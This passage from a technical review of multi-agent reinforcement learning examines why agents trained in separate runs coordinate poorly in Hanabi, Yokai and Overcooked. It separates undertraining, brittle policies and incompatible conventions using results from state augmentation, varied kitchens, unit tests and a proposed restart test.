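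Passing the screen is weak evidence that a run will play well with new partners. Lucas and Allen compared nine Hanabi methods with self-play scores between 21.6 and 24.2 and found almost no correlation (0.055) between a method's self-play score and its cross-play score, measured by pairing different runs of that method.

Hu and colleagues removed runs differently in their Other-Play paper. They trained twelve Hanabi runs with each of four methods, using four network designs and three seeds per design. The methods were SAD (the Simplified Action Decoder, a self-play method designed for Hanabi) alone, SAD with Other-Play, SAD with an auxiliary task in which agents predict whether their own cards are playable, and SAD with both. For each method, they reported the mean cross-play score with all twelve runs and without the worst run. The last column of the table can be calculated from the other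 two cross-play columns, because each run appears in 22 of the 132 off-diagonal cells.

| Method | Self-play | Cross-play, all 12 runs | Cross-play without the worst run | Worst run's mean score with the others |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| SAD | 23.97 | 2.52 | 3.02 | about 0 |
| SAD with Other-Play | 23.93 | 15.32 | 18.28 | about 0.5 |
| SAD with the auxiliary task | 24.09 | 17.65 | 21.09 | about 0.5 |
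| SAD with both | 24.06 | 22.07 | 22.49 | about 20 |

With the auxiliary task alone, a single run accounts for more than half of the 6.4-point gap. With plain SAD, removing a run changes the gap very little, because nearly every run fails with nearly every other. Comparing results with and without a run is therefore a good way to tell whether a gap comes from a few outliers or from the whole group.

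However, it does not screen for suboptimality, because the removed runs had learned Hanabi very well. The standard errors of the self-play scores are 0.04 or less, too small for any run to have played badly with its own partner. Yet in three of the four groups, the removed runs were almost useless as partners for the other runs. In the group trained with both additions, even the worst run averaged about 20. Hu and colleagues describe one probable reason. In the group trained with SAD and Other-Play, the worst partner for the best agent used every colour hint to mean "play your fifth card". Dropping such a run as a training failure would discard evidence of an incompatible convention.

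### When filtering hides an unreliable method

Filtering can make a method look better than it is. Suppose half of a method's runs fail with everyone and the other half score 100 with each other. The mean cross-play score is 100 after filtering but about 25 without it, because only about a quarter of random pairings contain two competent runs.

Both figures can be useful, depending on what designers can do by themselves. Anyone can check a run's self-play score and train again if it is low. In this example, getting a usable agent would then take two runs on average, and the designer would need to know nothing about its future partners. Filtering by self-play score therefore mostly hides the computing time spent on discarded runs.

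A filter on cross-play is harder to justify, because designers cannot test their agent with a stranger's agent in advance. They can train several runs, compare them with each other and keep the most compatible one, as Hu and colleagues did when they chose agents to play with people. But the score used to choose a run will tend to overstate how compatible it is, so a fair test needs new partners. Forkel and colleagues picked a training setting for its high cross-play score in Hanabi, then trained new runs with that setting to avoid a similar selection bias. Readers need to know how many runs any filter removed and the scores before and after.

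Wolski and colleagues discarded 11 of their 22 versions of Other-Play because they averaged less than 5 points in self-play. They had trained eight Yokai policies for each version, 176 in all. They started with three types of neural network and two entropy settings, then varied details such as the initial weights, the number of layers, the size of the training batches and the discount factor. All the remaining versions used recurrent networks, which can carry information from one turn to the next.

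The threshold seems well chosen because it is just above the 4 points that the safe strategy scores, so a version that learned nothing better would not pass.

The 11 remaining versions averaged 4.89 points within a version (95% confidence interval 4.61 to 5.17) and 4.85 between versions (4.75 to 4.94). The researchers used Forkel and colleagues' method, so each run met one partner from each version. The second interval may still be slightly too narrow because each run appears once for every other version. Without correcting for this, the two intervals are compatible with a true difference of up to about 0.3 points. This is much smaller than the 1.8 points that Other-Play agents lost in Ruhdorfer and colleagues' experiments when they were paired with partners from other runs instead of their own.

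The filter kept or removed whole versions, so some weak runs remained. In one surviving version, three of the eight runs were clearly worse than the rest. Wolski and colleagues warn that these runs would take part in a disproportionate number of pairings if every run played every other. But the three runs appear in 18 of the 28 possible pairs, or 64%, and randomly chosen separate pairs would include them equally often on average. Separate pairs give a more reliable error estimate, but they do not reduce the average effect of weak runs on the mean.

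Wolski and colleagues reasonably discarded half of the versions for the question they asked, since a designer who had built one of the discarded versions would have noticed its low self-play score. The discarded versions are still informative, because two teams could agree to use Other-Play, choose different but ordinary-looking settings, and find that one team's agent could barely play.

Wolski and colleagues tested only Other-Play, and only in Yokai. They leave open whether the result holds in other games or for agents trained with Q-learning or Off-Belief Learning. Partners trained by a different method can be much harder to play with. Lucas and Allen found that Hanabi agents from different Off-Belief Learning runs averaged 24.2 points with each other, but only 5.2 with agents trained by other methods.

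### When a small gap means failure

The gap measures how much a team's performance drops when its partners change, so a team that never learned the task has no gap. Ruhdorfer and colleagues' results in Yokai include several such teams. Most entries below are averages over 12 runs, and all but the last are for agents with the memory aid. "Ordinary self-play" means independent PPO, a standard learning algorithm that does nothing special to prepare agents for new partners.

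| Yokai version | Method | Self-play | Cross-play | Gap |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2 players, 9 cards | Ordinary self-play | 7.5 | 1.6 | 5.9 |
| | High entropy | 7.5 | 4.1 | 3.4 |
| | Other-Play | 6.6 | 4.8 | 1.8 |
| | Off-Belief Learning, level 5 | 4.8 | 2.5 | 2.3 |
| 3 players, 9 cards | Ordinary self-play | 7.8 | 0.2 | 7.6 |
| | High entropy | 0.9 | 0.9 | 0.0 |
| | Other-Play | 3.0 | 1.2 | 1.8 |
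| 4 players, 9 cards | Ordinary self-play | 0.5 | 0.1 | 0.4 |
| | High entropy | 0.7 | 0.7 | 0.0 |
| | Other-Play | 0.2 | 0.1 | 0.1 |
| 2 players, 16 cards | Ordinary self-play | 0.0 | 0.0 | 0.0 |
| 2 players, 9 cards, no memory aid | Other-Play | 0.0 | 0.0 | 0.0 |

Ranking these results from smallest gap to largest would put the worst teams first, because a team that fails equally with all partners has no gap. Ordinary self-play scored 0.0 with both familiar and unfamiliar partners in the 16-card game. Other-Play did too in the nine-card game when agents had to remember the cards themselves. A larger network with a better memory raised both scores only to 0.3.

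The high-entropy agents in the three-player game learned to end the game at the first opportunity. This earns the maximum of 25 points if the cards happen to start in the right groups, which they did in 3% or 4% of games, for an average score of 0.9. Runs that learn this strategy are perfectly compatible with each other because it doesn't require a partner.

Equal gaps can also reflect different problems. In both the two-player and the three-player game, Other-Play teams scored 1.8 points lower with new partners than with their original ones. But with their original partners, the two-player teams averaged 6.6, while the three-player teams averaged 3.0 and won by stopping early in only 27% of their games. The three-player teams needed better training before anyone could say much about their ability to cooperate with new partners.

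Off-Belief Learning is harder to judge. Its agents improve in levels, and each level interprets past actions as if the level below had produced them. From level 1 to level 5, the self-play score rose from 4.0 to 4.8, while cross-play stayed between 2.1 and 2.8. No level would have passed Wolski and colleagues' threshold of 5. The method is meant to trade some self-play score for compatibility, but here the agents still lost about half of their score with new partners. Ruhdorfer and colleagues leave the reason for later work.

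Ordinary self-play passes the screen in the two-player and three-player games with nine cards and the memory aid, yet it has the two largest gaps in the table there. Ruhdorfer and colleagues argue that if the difficulty lay in exploring the game or working out which actions earned the reward, self-play scores would have been lower too. This is a sound argument against suboptimal training as the main cause. Five people who played 25 games without the memory aid averaged 5.7, compared with 4.8 for the best cross-play result, which suggests that cross-play can improve, but the sample is too small to be more than a rough guide.

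The two-player games also show how the mixed teams went wrong. With their own partners, ordinary self-play agents stopped early in 89% of games and were right to do so 92% of the time. With new partners they were more cautious but much less accurate, stopping early in 35% of games and being right half the time. Other-Play agents changed less. They stopped early in 90% of games with familiar partners and 75% with new ones, and their accuracy fell from 93% to 83%.

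To see what information the agents stored about the board, Ruhdorfer and colleagues trained simple classifiers on self-play games to predict the colours of the cards from each agent's internal memory. The classifiers became less accurate when the agent played with a partner it had not trained with. This could happen because the agent misunderstood its partner's hints or because it faced arrangements of cards it had never met in training.

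## Retraining agents on more varied states

If a gap remains after the weak runs are removed, the cause may be brittle policies or incompatible conventions. One way to separate them is to retrain the agents on many more states, still with only their own partners, and then repeat the cross-play test. Cross-play performance should recover if brittleness caused the failures, but change little if the runs had settled on incompatible conventions, as in the Cat-Dog game.

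### State-augmented self-play

After playing Overcooked with the agents that Carroll and colleagues had put online, Gessler and colleagues began to suspect that the agents' policies were brittle. In Cramped Room, the simplest kitchen, a person could disrupt the agents just by leaving plates on several counters. The agents could do every step needed to make more soup, but they stood still in corners or kept putting down an onion and picking it up again.

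Ordinary training offers little practice in such situations. Every episode starts from the same arrangement, and nothing in the kitchen happens by chance, so a team meets only the states that its own actions lead to. Gessler and colleagues' method, state-augmented self-play, changes where the episodes start. For each kitchen, they trained ten runs as follows:

1. Before any training, they paired the runs in every combination and recorded the games.
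2. They saved every tenth state in a shared buffer, so a 400-step game would supply 40 states.
3. They trained each run in self-play for a tenth of the usual training time, starting every episode from a state picked at random from the buffer.
4. They emptied the buffer and repeated the process with the partly trained agents, for ten rounds in all.

The first buffer comes from agents that act almost at random. Later buffers contain the situations that competent but mismatched cooks create. A pair that gets stuck stays in nearly the same state for the rest of the game, which fills the buffer with near-copies of that state. The agents should therefore get extra practice in the states where mixed teams get stuck.

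The augmented runs trained for 10 million steps, as long as the ordinary runs, with the same network and settings. Other runs helped to create the starting states, but each agent trained only with a copy of itself. The agents had no memory and chose each action from the current state of the kitchen alone, so an agent that started in the middle of a game had the same information as one that had reached that point by playing.

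### Results in the five standard kitchens

Gessler and colleagues played 500 episodes with every pairing. The last two columns below follow from their averages.

| Kitchen | Ordinary: self-play, cross-play | Gap | Augmented: self-play, cross-play | Gap | Share of gap removed | Cross-play as a share of self-play |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Cramped Room | 259, 257 | 2 | 259, 255 | 4 | – | 99% → 98% |
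| Asymmetric Advantages | 278, 278 | 0 | 277, 276 | 1 | – | 100% → 100% |
| Coordination Ring | 214, 96 | 118 | 269, 198 | 71 | 40% | 45% → 74% |
| Forced Coordination | 199, 138 | 61 | 200, 193 | 8 | 87% | 69% → 97% |
| Counter Circuit | 163, 59 | 104 | 184, 140 | 44 | 58% | 36% → 76% |

Two of the kitchens had almost no gap to begin with. Gessler and colleagues suggest that these kitchens allow only a few high-scoring strategies, so new partners rarely do anything surprising.

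The result is clearest in Forced Coordination, where cross-play rose by 55 points while self-play hardly changed, so better training in general cannot explain the gain. Some pairs of agents from ordinary runs averaged less than one delivered soup there. After augmentation, no pair failed completely in any kitchen.

Gessler and colleagues conclude that the gap is "largely attributable to poor state coverage" and write that augmentation nearly closes it in every kitchen. The results support the first claim better than the second. The three large gaps fell by 57% in total, from 283 to 123. In Coordination Ring and Counter Circuit, mixed teams still earned about a quarter less than teams from a single run.

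The results are also quite uncertain because each group has only ten runs. If each run counts only once, as Forkel and colleagues recommend, a group provides five separate pairs. The standard error is then roughly 39 for the 102-point rise in cross-play in Coordination Ring, 31 for the 81-point rise in Counter Circuit and 33 for the 55-point rise in Forced Coordination. The true errors are probably smaller, because 90 pairings contain more information than five. Still, the improvement is least certain in Forced Coordination, where augmentation removed the largest share of the gap.

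### Why state coverage may not explain the whole improvement

In Coordination Ring, augmentation also raised the self-play return, so the ordinary runs were suboptimal, whether or not they were also brittle. Starting in the middle of a game can help agents discover routines they would rarely find from the usual start, such as keeping both pots in use.

The 40% figure is hard to interpret because self-play scores rose along with cross-play scores. Cross-play scores more than doubled to 198, close to the 214 that ordinary teams earned with their own partners, but the gap shrank by only 47 points.

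The improvement was also uneven. About half of the augmented runs in Coordination Ring scored much as before in self-play, while some reached about 300. Such differences can create a gap between self-play and cross-play scores even when no policy is brittle and no conventions clash. Suppose that five runs earn 225 with their own partners and five earn 313, which roughly matches the reported mean and spread. If every mixed team worked at the pace of its slower member, the mean cross-play score would be about 245 and the gap would be 24, a third of the 71 points that remain.

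Other researchers' results also suggest that some of the original runs were undertrained. Kang, Lee and colleagues (2026), in *Shaping Zero-Shot Coordination via State Blocking*, trained ten ordinary self-play runs per kitchen for 30 million steps, three times as long as Gessler and colleagues. The two studies' self-play averages seem comparable, since Kang, Lee and colleagues' were similar in Cramped Room (253), Forced Coordination (200) and Counter Circuit (158). But their runs averaged 287 in Coordination Ring and 500 in Asymmetric Advantages, where Gessler and colleagues' runs earned 278. All ten of Gessler and colleagues' runs in Asymmetric Advantages apparently shared a weakness, which went unnoticed because there was no gap in that kitchen.

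Kang and colleagues also found much larger gaps: 190 instead of 61 in Forced Coordination, 246 instead of 118 in Coordination Ring, and 66 instead of 2 in Cramped Room. The reason is unclear. Longer training may have narrowed their agents' routines. The entropy coefficient may also matter. Gessler and colleagues set it to 0.04, four times the value they used for self-play in OvercookedV2, which may have led their ordinary agents to visit more states. The percentages in the table describe only one implementation, so researchers who want to explain a gap in their own agents need to retrain those agents.

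The shared buffer creates another problem because the ten augmented runs are no longer independent. In Coordination Ring, a saved state might show both cooks halfway round the loop with their hands full, facing clockwise. The easiest way to finish the job is to keep going clockwise. If most saved states look like this, the buffer pushes all ten runs towards the same direction, even though they never train together. Cross-play scores would then rise because the runs shared a convention, and researchers could wrongly attribute the rise to better state coverage.

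Researchers can share states in this way for a diagnosis, as long as they check for such alignment, because they are testing whether practice in those states helps and don't have to deploy the agents. The procedure would break the rules of zero-shot coordination, however, because designers cannot collect states from games with each other's agents before those agents first meet.

### Controls for the retraining test

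Changing the starting states would help separate these explanations. Gessler and colleagues did not run the following controls, but each needs only small changes to the procedure.

| Where training episodes start | What a recovery in cross-play would suggest |
|---|---|
| States from each run's own self-play games | Starting in mid-game improves training in general |
| Reachable states generated at random | Varied practice helps without information about other runs |
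| States from unrelated runs, with a different set for each new run | Practice in mixed-team states helps without a common buffer |
| Two groups of runs with a separate buffer each, tested across groups | The benefit extends to partners who used another buffer |

The control that retrains agents on their own run's states is especially useful in Coordination Ring. If it also raised the self-play score to about 269 but left the cross-play score low, better training would explain the gain in self-play, and exposure to mixed-team states would explain the gain in cross-play.

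A buffer of states recorded from random play would contain few with a full pot or a plated dish, because cooks who act at random seldom finish a soup. If cross-play scores stayed low after training on such a buffer, the missing states might be the reason. Researchers can avoid this problem by constructing the states directly, placing cooks and ingredients in any arrangement the game allows. Knott and colleagues used diverse starting states for a related purpose.

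The two-group control would make the procedure a legitimate zero-shot method. Two designers could each privately train ten runs that share a buffer, then release one agent. The two released agents would have no training states in common. If teams that combined agents from both groups did clearly worse than teams that combined different runs from the same group, the buffer probably gave each group shared habits.

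Researchers can also check directly whether the runs have aligned on one convention. In Coordination Ring, they can record which way each run circles before and after augmentation. If the runs still differ and pairs with opposite habits now work well together, the agents have learned to cope with both directions. If all ten runs now circle the same way, the higher cross-play score is weak evidence about brittleness. In Forced Coordination, they could record which counter squares each run uses to hand over ingredients.

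### Training in many different kitchens

Jha and colleagues widened state coverage by changing the kitchen, without using a buffer. Their program takes one of the five standard kitchens, removes everything but the walls, and places a pot, an onion pile, a plate pile and a serving counter where the cooks can reach them. It then adds a second set of these items, puts the cooks in random positions and rotates half of the kitchens by 90 degrees. It can generate up to $1.16 \times 10^{17}$ solvable kitchens, and it discards any whose layout of items matches one of the five standard kitchens.

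Each of the six runs lasted 3 billion steps, and every agent played only with itself. The agents never saw the same kitchen twice, so they could not rely on a memorised route. The runs also shared no saved states, which avoided the problem of the common buffer.

On the five standard kitchens, which none of these runs had seen, mixed teams averaged 130.5. This was better than three methods whose agents had trained in those kitchens for just as long. The difference was even larger on 100 newly generated kitchens, where two of those methods scored zero. Both were designed for unfamiliar partners, but they had apparently taught agents a sequence of moves for one room. Changing partners does not change the room's layout, so this extreme brittleness plays no part in the ordinary gap between self-play and play with new partners.

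Jha and colleagues mapped where agents spent their time in Counter Circuit. Agents from one ordinary self-play run learned to circle clockwise, with the cook at the top doing more of the work. Agents from another run circled anticlockwise and relied more on the cook at the bottom, and agents from the two runs did badly together. An agent trained in many kitchens could work with both. It also moved around the room more evenly and spent time near both pots, while the ordinary agents seemed to use at most one.

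Kang and colleagues later trained ten runs with the same method and compared them with ordinary self-play:

| Kitchen | Ordinary: self-play, cross-play | Gap | Many kitchens: self-play, cross-play | Gap |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Cramped Room | 253, 187 | 66 | 221, 219 | 2 |
| Asymmetric Advantages | 500, 499 | 1 | 283, 251 | 32 |
| Coordination Ring | 287, 41 | 246 | 203, 175 | 28 |
| Forced Coordination | 200, 10 | 190 | 112, 81 | 31 |
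| Counter Circuit | 158, 32 | 126 | 82, 52 | 30 |

In Coordination Ring, cross-play scores rose more than fourfold, which is good evidence that brittleness had caused much of the loss. In Counter Circuit, the gap between self-play and cross-play fell by 96 points, or 76%, but cross-play rose by only 20 points. The other 76 points came from a drop in self-play. The share of the gap removed can therefore overstate an improvement as well as understate it, so researchers should always report the change in cross-play next to it.

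Unfinished training probably explains some of the low self-play scores. Jha and colleagues note that their agents were still improving after 3 billion steps. When they also made the training partner act partly at random, the average cross-play score in the standard kitchens fell from 130.5 to 28.2. These agents earned only about half as much reward during training because the added randomness made the task too hard to learn in the time available, so the drop doesn't show that varied partners are harmful.

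Their method also changes more than state coverage. Agents without memory failed to learn in either Overcooked or the Dual Destination game, so the successful agents may have used memory to adjust to a partner during an episode. Gessler and colleagues' agents could not do this, so their experiment better isolates the effect of coverage, even though it covers fewer situations.

Training on varied environments worked less well in a harder version of the Dual Destination game. Jha and colleagues added a second pair of goal squares, so that a team could succeed in four ways instead of two. With new partners, agents trained on many arrangements earned a normalised reward of 0.404, compared with 0.931 in the original game. Ordinary self-play agents earned 0.083. When a game has more equally good solutions, separate training runs are more likely to settle on different ones, but the game may also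 be harder to learn. The cross-play scores alone cannot separate these effects.

### When varied environments leave conventions in place

Zhang, Liang and colleagues (2026), in *Unifying Partner and Environment Diversity to Improve Human-AI Coordination*, found a clearer limit in a foraging game. Two agents on a grid earn a reward when both reach the same goal, out of two, and stay there. Agents trained by self-play on many goal positions did well on new positions with familiar partners. They scored lower with new partners, and when both the partner and the positions were new, they earned about half as much as agents trained with Zhang and colleagues' method.

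Random goal positions add only some of the states missing from an agent's training. In self-play, both agents learn to choose the same goal, so they rarely see a partner waiting at the other one, however many arrangements they practise on. State-augmented self-play would add those states, because mixed teams would produce them. Agents might still fail with new partners if agents in one run learn that the first player should give way and agents in another learn that the second should. Both players in a mixed team might then stay put, or both might switch goals. Low cross-play scores after augmentation would be good evidence that incompatible conventions caused the remaining loss.

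Zhang and colleagues also found conventions among agents trained in many kitchens. They placed a cook with an onion in the bottom left corner of Coordination Ring, facing up. Some agents preferred to go up and circle clockwise, while others preferred to go right and circle anticlockwise. To measure such disagreement, the researchers compared eight agents' action probabilities in the same states, with a score of 0 meaning that all of them act alike. Agents trained in many kitchens scored 0.245 in Coordination Ring, compared with 0.384 for agents trained in that kitchen alone. Averaged over the five standard kitchens, the two groups were almost equal, at 0.299 and 0.309. The comparison is rough because each group was measured on states from its own games. It suggests that training in varied kitchens helps mainly by teaching agents to cope with different habits, since it did little to make the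 agents' habits alike.

Zhang and colleagues use the differences that remain in their method, Cross-Environment Co-Play. They first train several self-play agents across many kitchens and save early, middle and late versions of each. They then train a new agent with these frozen partners, again across many kitchens. The new agent also learns to predict the next state, which depends partly on what its partner will do. Agents trained this way had higher average cross-play scores in the standard kitchens than agents trained only by self-play across kitchens. They also earned the most with 73 human players in Coordination Ring and Counter Circuit. Cross-play scores were clearly lower without the prediction task.

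Retraining on more varied states is a promising way to build cooperative agents but a poor test for brittleness. The retrained agent encounters unfamiliar states and unfamiliar conventions at the same time, so an improvement could come from exposure to either.

Kang and colleagues' own method, State-Blocked Coordination, has the same limitation. It trains a partner that loses reward for going near certain states, so the partner has to find a detour. The main agent plays half of its games with this partner and half with a copy of itself. If $\tilde{\mathcal{S}}$ is the set of blocked states and $\alpha$ the size of the penalty, the simplest version of the partner's reward is

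$$\tilde R = R - \alpha\,\mathbb{1}[s_{t+1} \in \tilde{\mathcal{S}}],$$

where the last term applies only if the next state is blocked. The method gradually stops blocking states that are essential to the task, such as the one where a cook picks up a plate.

In Coordination Ring, these agents averaged 333 in self-play and 316 in cross-play, so mixed teams scored more than Gessler and colleagues' augmented agents did in self-play. In Counter Circuit, the averages were 246 and 168. At least in Coordination Ring, these results support Gessler and colleagues' broader view that standard Overcooked penalises agents very little for lacking a shared convention. They don't show that state coverage alone is enough, because the detours also expose the agent to new habits.

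### Unfamiliar histories in Hanabi

State augmentation suits agents without memory. An agent with memory bases its choices on everything it has observed and done so far. When a training episode starts from a saved state, the agent's memory is blank. In cross-play, it reaches the same state with a memory of its new partner's behaviour, so the situation may still be unfamiliar. This may be one reason augmentation helped so little in OvercookedV2, where the agents had memory.

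The problem is especially serious in Hanabi, where players must work out their own cards from past hints. In *Off-Team Learning* (2022), Cui, Hu and colleagues looked for a way to train agents on histories that other partners create. Simply adding those partners to training would make the cause of failure harder to identify, because the agent would also learn what their hints mean. Agents trained with Off-Belief Learning interpret past actions without regard to who took them, so they can practise on other partners' games without learning those partners' conventions.

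Cui and colleagues trained five runs at each of five levels of Off-Belief Learning. In the ordinary version, mean cross-play peaked at 24.10 points at level 3 and fell to 23.99 at level 5, about 0.3 points below self-play. They then trained each level with partners from its own level and the levels directly below and above. At level 5, this raised cross-play to 24.24. Cross-play reached 24.30 when they also trained the belief model, the network that predicts which cards an agent holds, with the same variety, and the gap fell to about 0.04 points. Brittleness therefore explains nearly all of this gap, which was already small because Off-Belief Learning had removed most arbitrary conventions.

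A second experiment shows that poor coverage can also lower self-play. At each level, the belief model learns from games played by the level below, but the agent uses it in its own, better games. The mismatch is greatest at level 1, because the level below plays at random and scores almost nothing. To make the effect easier to see, Cui and colleagues reduced the number of wrong plays that end the game from three to two and let impossible guesses about a hand corrupt the agent's input. The ordinary belief model then produced a possible hand at only 83% of time steps, and cross-play averaged 16.71. A belief model that also trained on the better player's histories produced a possible hand at over 99.5% of time steps, and cross-play averaged 21.15.

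The normalised gap was less than 2% in both cases, so the ordinary agents had lost about as much with their own partners as with new ones. A researcher who looked only at the cross-play matrix would have blamed suboptimal training. The agents were suboptimal, but the underlying cause was that their network had been trained on too few histories.

Cui and colleagues also tried two partners built in other ways. Rank bot is a separately trained agent, and clone bot imitates human players. They added 3,200 recorded games by one of these bots to an agent's training, still without teaching the agent the bot's conventions. The average score rose from 14.47 to 15.66 with rank bot and from 16.19 to 16.64 with clone bot. The agents also caused about a quarter fewer losses from the team playing too many wrong cards.

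Ordinary agents from different runs averaged 23.66 with each other, so the extra games recovered only about 13% of the shortfall with rank bot and 6% with clone bot. Some of the remaining shortfall may be impossible to recover because the bots are weaker players, and 3,200 games may be too few to cover the histories the bots create. But the extra games nearly closed the gap between runs, and this contrast suggests that conventions matter much more when partners come from a different training method.

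## Testing trained agents in unfamiliar states

Retraining shows what agents could learn with more varied practice, but not where existing agents go wrong. It is also impractical when a single run takes days. Researchers can instead place existing agents in chosen states and watch what they do.

### Unit tests for states and partners

Software engineers write unit tests, which are short checks that part of a program gives the right output for a given input. Knott and colleagues applied the idea to agents that play Overcooked. Each test puts an agent in a situation where a person could easily say what it should do. The agent passes if it does that within a time limit.

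In a state test, the partner's behaviour hardly matters. For example, if a finished soup is on a counter, the agent should pick it up and deliver it. A partner test requires the agent to take its partner's behaviour into account. If both cooks are carrying an onion and the partner is closer to using its own, the agent should put its onion down, but that would be a mistake with a partner who never moved. Some partner tests also require memory, because the agent has to watch for a while to notice that its partner has stopped playing and that it should take over the partner's work.

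The suite covers ten situations, each in several versions, because a small change in where the cooks stand can alter what a learned policy does. Knott and colleagues developed the method on the standard kitchens, then designed four new ones so the results would not depend on kitchens they already knew well. They ran each test 50 times. The learned agents all had memory and had trained with models of human players. Some of these models imitated recorded games, and others were planners with human-like flaws.

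No learned agent scored above 65%. A hand-built planner, tuned for the best possible play, scored 86% on the state tests, 95% on the partner tests and 75% on the memory tests, so the tests were passable. The 75% is odd because the planner's only memory is a rule that makes it move at random when it has been stuck for some time. Some of the memory tests may not require much memory.

Knott and colleagues also ran the tests on the human models and found differences that were not apparent from average returns. With a fixed set of partners, the best imitators and the planners fitted to human data earned similar average returns, 71.8 and 77.7. But on the state tests, the imitators scored 21% and the planners 81%.

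None of the learned agents came from self-play, so the 65% ceiling does not measure how brittle self-play agents are. To investigate a gap, researchers could run the state tests on each run's agent with its own training partner in the other role. A clash between runs could not cause a failure in these tests. A perfect score would not rule out a clash, however, because Knott and colleagues left out situations with several reasonable answers, which are the kind that conventions settle. For instance, when the partner is empty-handed, an agent could sensibly fetch either an onion or a dish, depending on how the partner likes to play.

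### Better test scores without better returns

Knott and colleagues also trained some agents starting from states that people had reached when playing with each other. These agents did better in nearly every category of test. But their average return with 20 held-out partners, half of them imitators and half planners, stayed flat for agents that had trained with imitators and fell for those that had trained with planners.

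This result is hard to reconcile with brittleness as an explanation for poor teamwork, since agents that cope with more states should do better with new partners. Knott and colleagues compare it to image classifiers, which can become somewhat less accurate on ordinary images when trained to resist deliberately misleading ones. The experiment's design may also have contributed. The held-out partners were of the same two types as the training partners, so ordinary training may already have covered most of the states they would create. Average return also gives little weight to rare situations, which are the situations the tests cover.

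The choice of starting states probably matters too. Knott and colleagues suggested that two people playing together may reach different states than a person playing with an agent, in which case the extra practice would be in the wrong states. In state-augmented self-play, by contrast, the starting states came from the same kind of mixed teams used in the final test, and cross-play scores rose sharply.

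Failing a state test therefore shows that a policy is brittle somewhere, but not that this brittleness causes the gap. To show that, researchers need to test agents in the states that mixed teams reach.

### Finding states where agents fail

Hand-written tests depend on someone thinking of the right situations. Gross, Betten and Spieker (2026), in *Testing for Coordination Failures in Cooperative Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning*, automate part of the search for agents trained by Q-learning. Teammates who share a reward should expect about the same return from the same state, so a large disagreement may be a sign of trouble. For two agents, the disagreement in state $s$ is

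$$D(s) = \left|\max_{a} Q_1(o_1, a) - \max_{a} Q_2(o_2, a)\right|,$$

where $o_1$ and $o_2$ are the agents' observations and $Q_i(o_i, a)$ is the return that agent $i$ expects after action $a$. The method plays an episode only if $D(s)$ at the starting state is above a threshold, which it sets so that about one state in ten qualifies.

In a game where one agent tells another which landmark to visit, random testing found 1,250 failures in 25,000 episodes. A failure is a return in roughly the lowest 5% of ordinary play. The new method, combined with a search algorithm, found 1,008 failures in 4,444 episodes. It did not help in every game, and it misses disagreements that arise later in an episode. Teammates' estimates can also differ only because one of them sees something the other cannot.

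Gross and colleagues point out that a low return could mean either that the agents made incompatible choices or that one of them played badly. But they tested teams that had trained together, so conventions from different runs could not have clashed. The states they found would be good candidates for unit tests.

Other agents can also supply unfamiliar states. *Measuring and Characterizing Generalization in Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2018) describes three ways to put an agent in states it could reach but normally doesn't: make it take a few random actions, let a person play first, or let another agent play first. In *Can Agents Run Relay Race with Strangers?* (2023), Lan, Zhang and Hsieh used the third approach. They trained 160 agents to control simulated walking robots, ten for each combination of four robots and four learning algorithms, and started each agent in the middle of another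 agent's most successful episodes.

Agents trained to control a humanoid robot with the learning algorithm PPO failed from 3.9% of their own states but from 81.6% of the states that other PPO agents had reached. The first figure serves as a control, showing that a competent agent could carry on from nearly all of these states. Lan and colleagues saw that each agent kept its balance by holding a particular posture, so an agent that took over from another had to change the posture without falling. With a four-legged robot, which is much harder to tip over, PPO agents failed from only 3.5% of other PPO agents' states.

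These robots had no partners, so incompatible conventions could not have caused their failures. Brittleness alone can make an agent fail in most of the states that a differently trained agent creates, even when both have learned the same task well.

### The restart test

The same idea suggests a direct test for a cooperative gap, which is to place one run's original team in a state from a failed cross-play episode and see whether the team recovers. No published study appears to have done this, so the procedure below is a proposal.

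Suppose an agent from run A and an agent from run B play Overcooked together and stop delivering soups. The researchers save states at regular intervals. From each saved state, they start three teams: A's original pair, B's original pair and the mixed pair again. They compare each original pair's return with the return it gets from its own self-play states with the same amount of time left.

| A's team | B's team | Mixed team | Most likely explanation |
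|---|---|---|---|
| Fails | Recovers | Fails | A's policies are brittle in this state, and B's success shows that recovery is possible |
| Fails | Fails | Fails | Both runs are brittle here, or no team could recover |
| Recovers | Recovers | Fails | The two runs' habits clash, or the mixed team runs into trouble in a later state |
| Recovers | Recovers | Recovers | The first failure was bad luck, or the restart removed its cause |

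The agents that stalled in Cramped Room when a person left plates on the counters would probably stall with their own partners too, which would point to brittle policies. In the Narrow Tunnel game, two agents from different runs may keep pushing towards the middle square. Either original team would get through at once from the same position, because its members agree on who goes first, so the mixed team's failure points to incompatible conventions.

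When both original teams fail, a planner or a third run can help establish whether recovery was possible. When both succeed, the researchers should repeat the test with later states from the same episode. If both teams recover from all of these states, brittleness is an unlikely explanation. But one teammate may have rescued the other, for instance by clearing the plates while its partner stood still, so it helps to record which agent did the work. States from one episode are also closely related, as are episodes that involve the same run, so researchers cannot use extra restarts in place of extra runs.

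### How hidden information and memory complicate a restart

The restart test works best when agents see the whole state and have no memory. With hidden information, a convention can look like brittleness. Suppose that in the Cat-Dog game, run A's team turns the light on for cats and run B's team turns it on for dogs. B's Alice sees a dog and turns the light on, and A's Bob wrongly guesses a cat. If the researchers restart the game just after her signal, A's team fails again and B's succeeds. The table would wrongly classify A's policies as brittle, because Bob knows this signal well but has learned the opposite meaning.

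The Button Game gives the same pattern for a different reason. B's Alice lights a bulb that A's Bob has never seen. When play starts from that point, A's team does badly and B's team succeeds. Starting earlier doesn't distinguish the two games either. If play begins before Alice has acted, in both games the original teams succeed and the mixed team does badly.

To tell the familiar light from the new bulb, researchers would need more evidence, such as how often Bob saw the same observation in training. This is harder in Hanabi because game histories are long and nearly every one is new. Cui and colleagues define a player's belief about the hidden cards as a function of both the history and the policies that produced it. If A's team takes over a game that B's agent helped to play, A's agents will interpret the hints from B's agent as if they came from a member of their own team.

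If agents have memory, researchers must also decide what the agents should remember when the game restarts. A blank memory in the middle of a game may itself be unfamiliar, so a team could fail because of the blank memory rather than the saved state. Researchers can check for this by restarting each team with blank memories from states it reached in self-play.

The researchers could instead keep the memory of the failed episode. A's first agent has a real memory of it, but its original teammate was not there. The researchers would have to feed that teammate the observations and actions of B's agent as though they were its own, which might give it a history it would never have produced.

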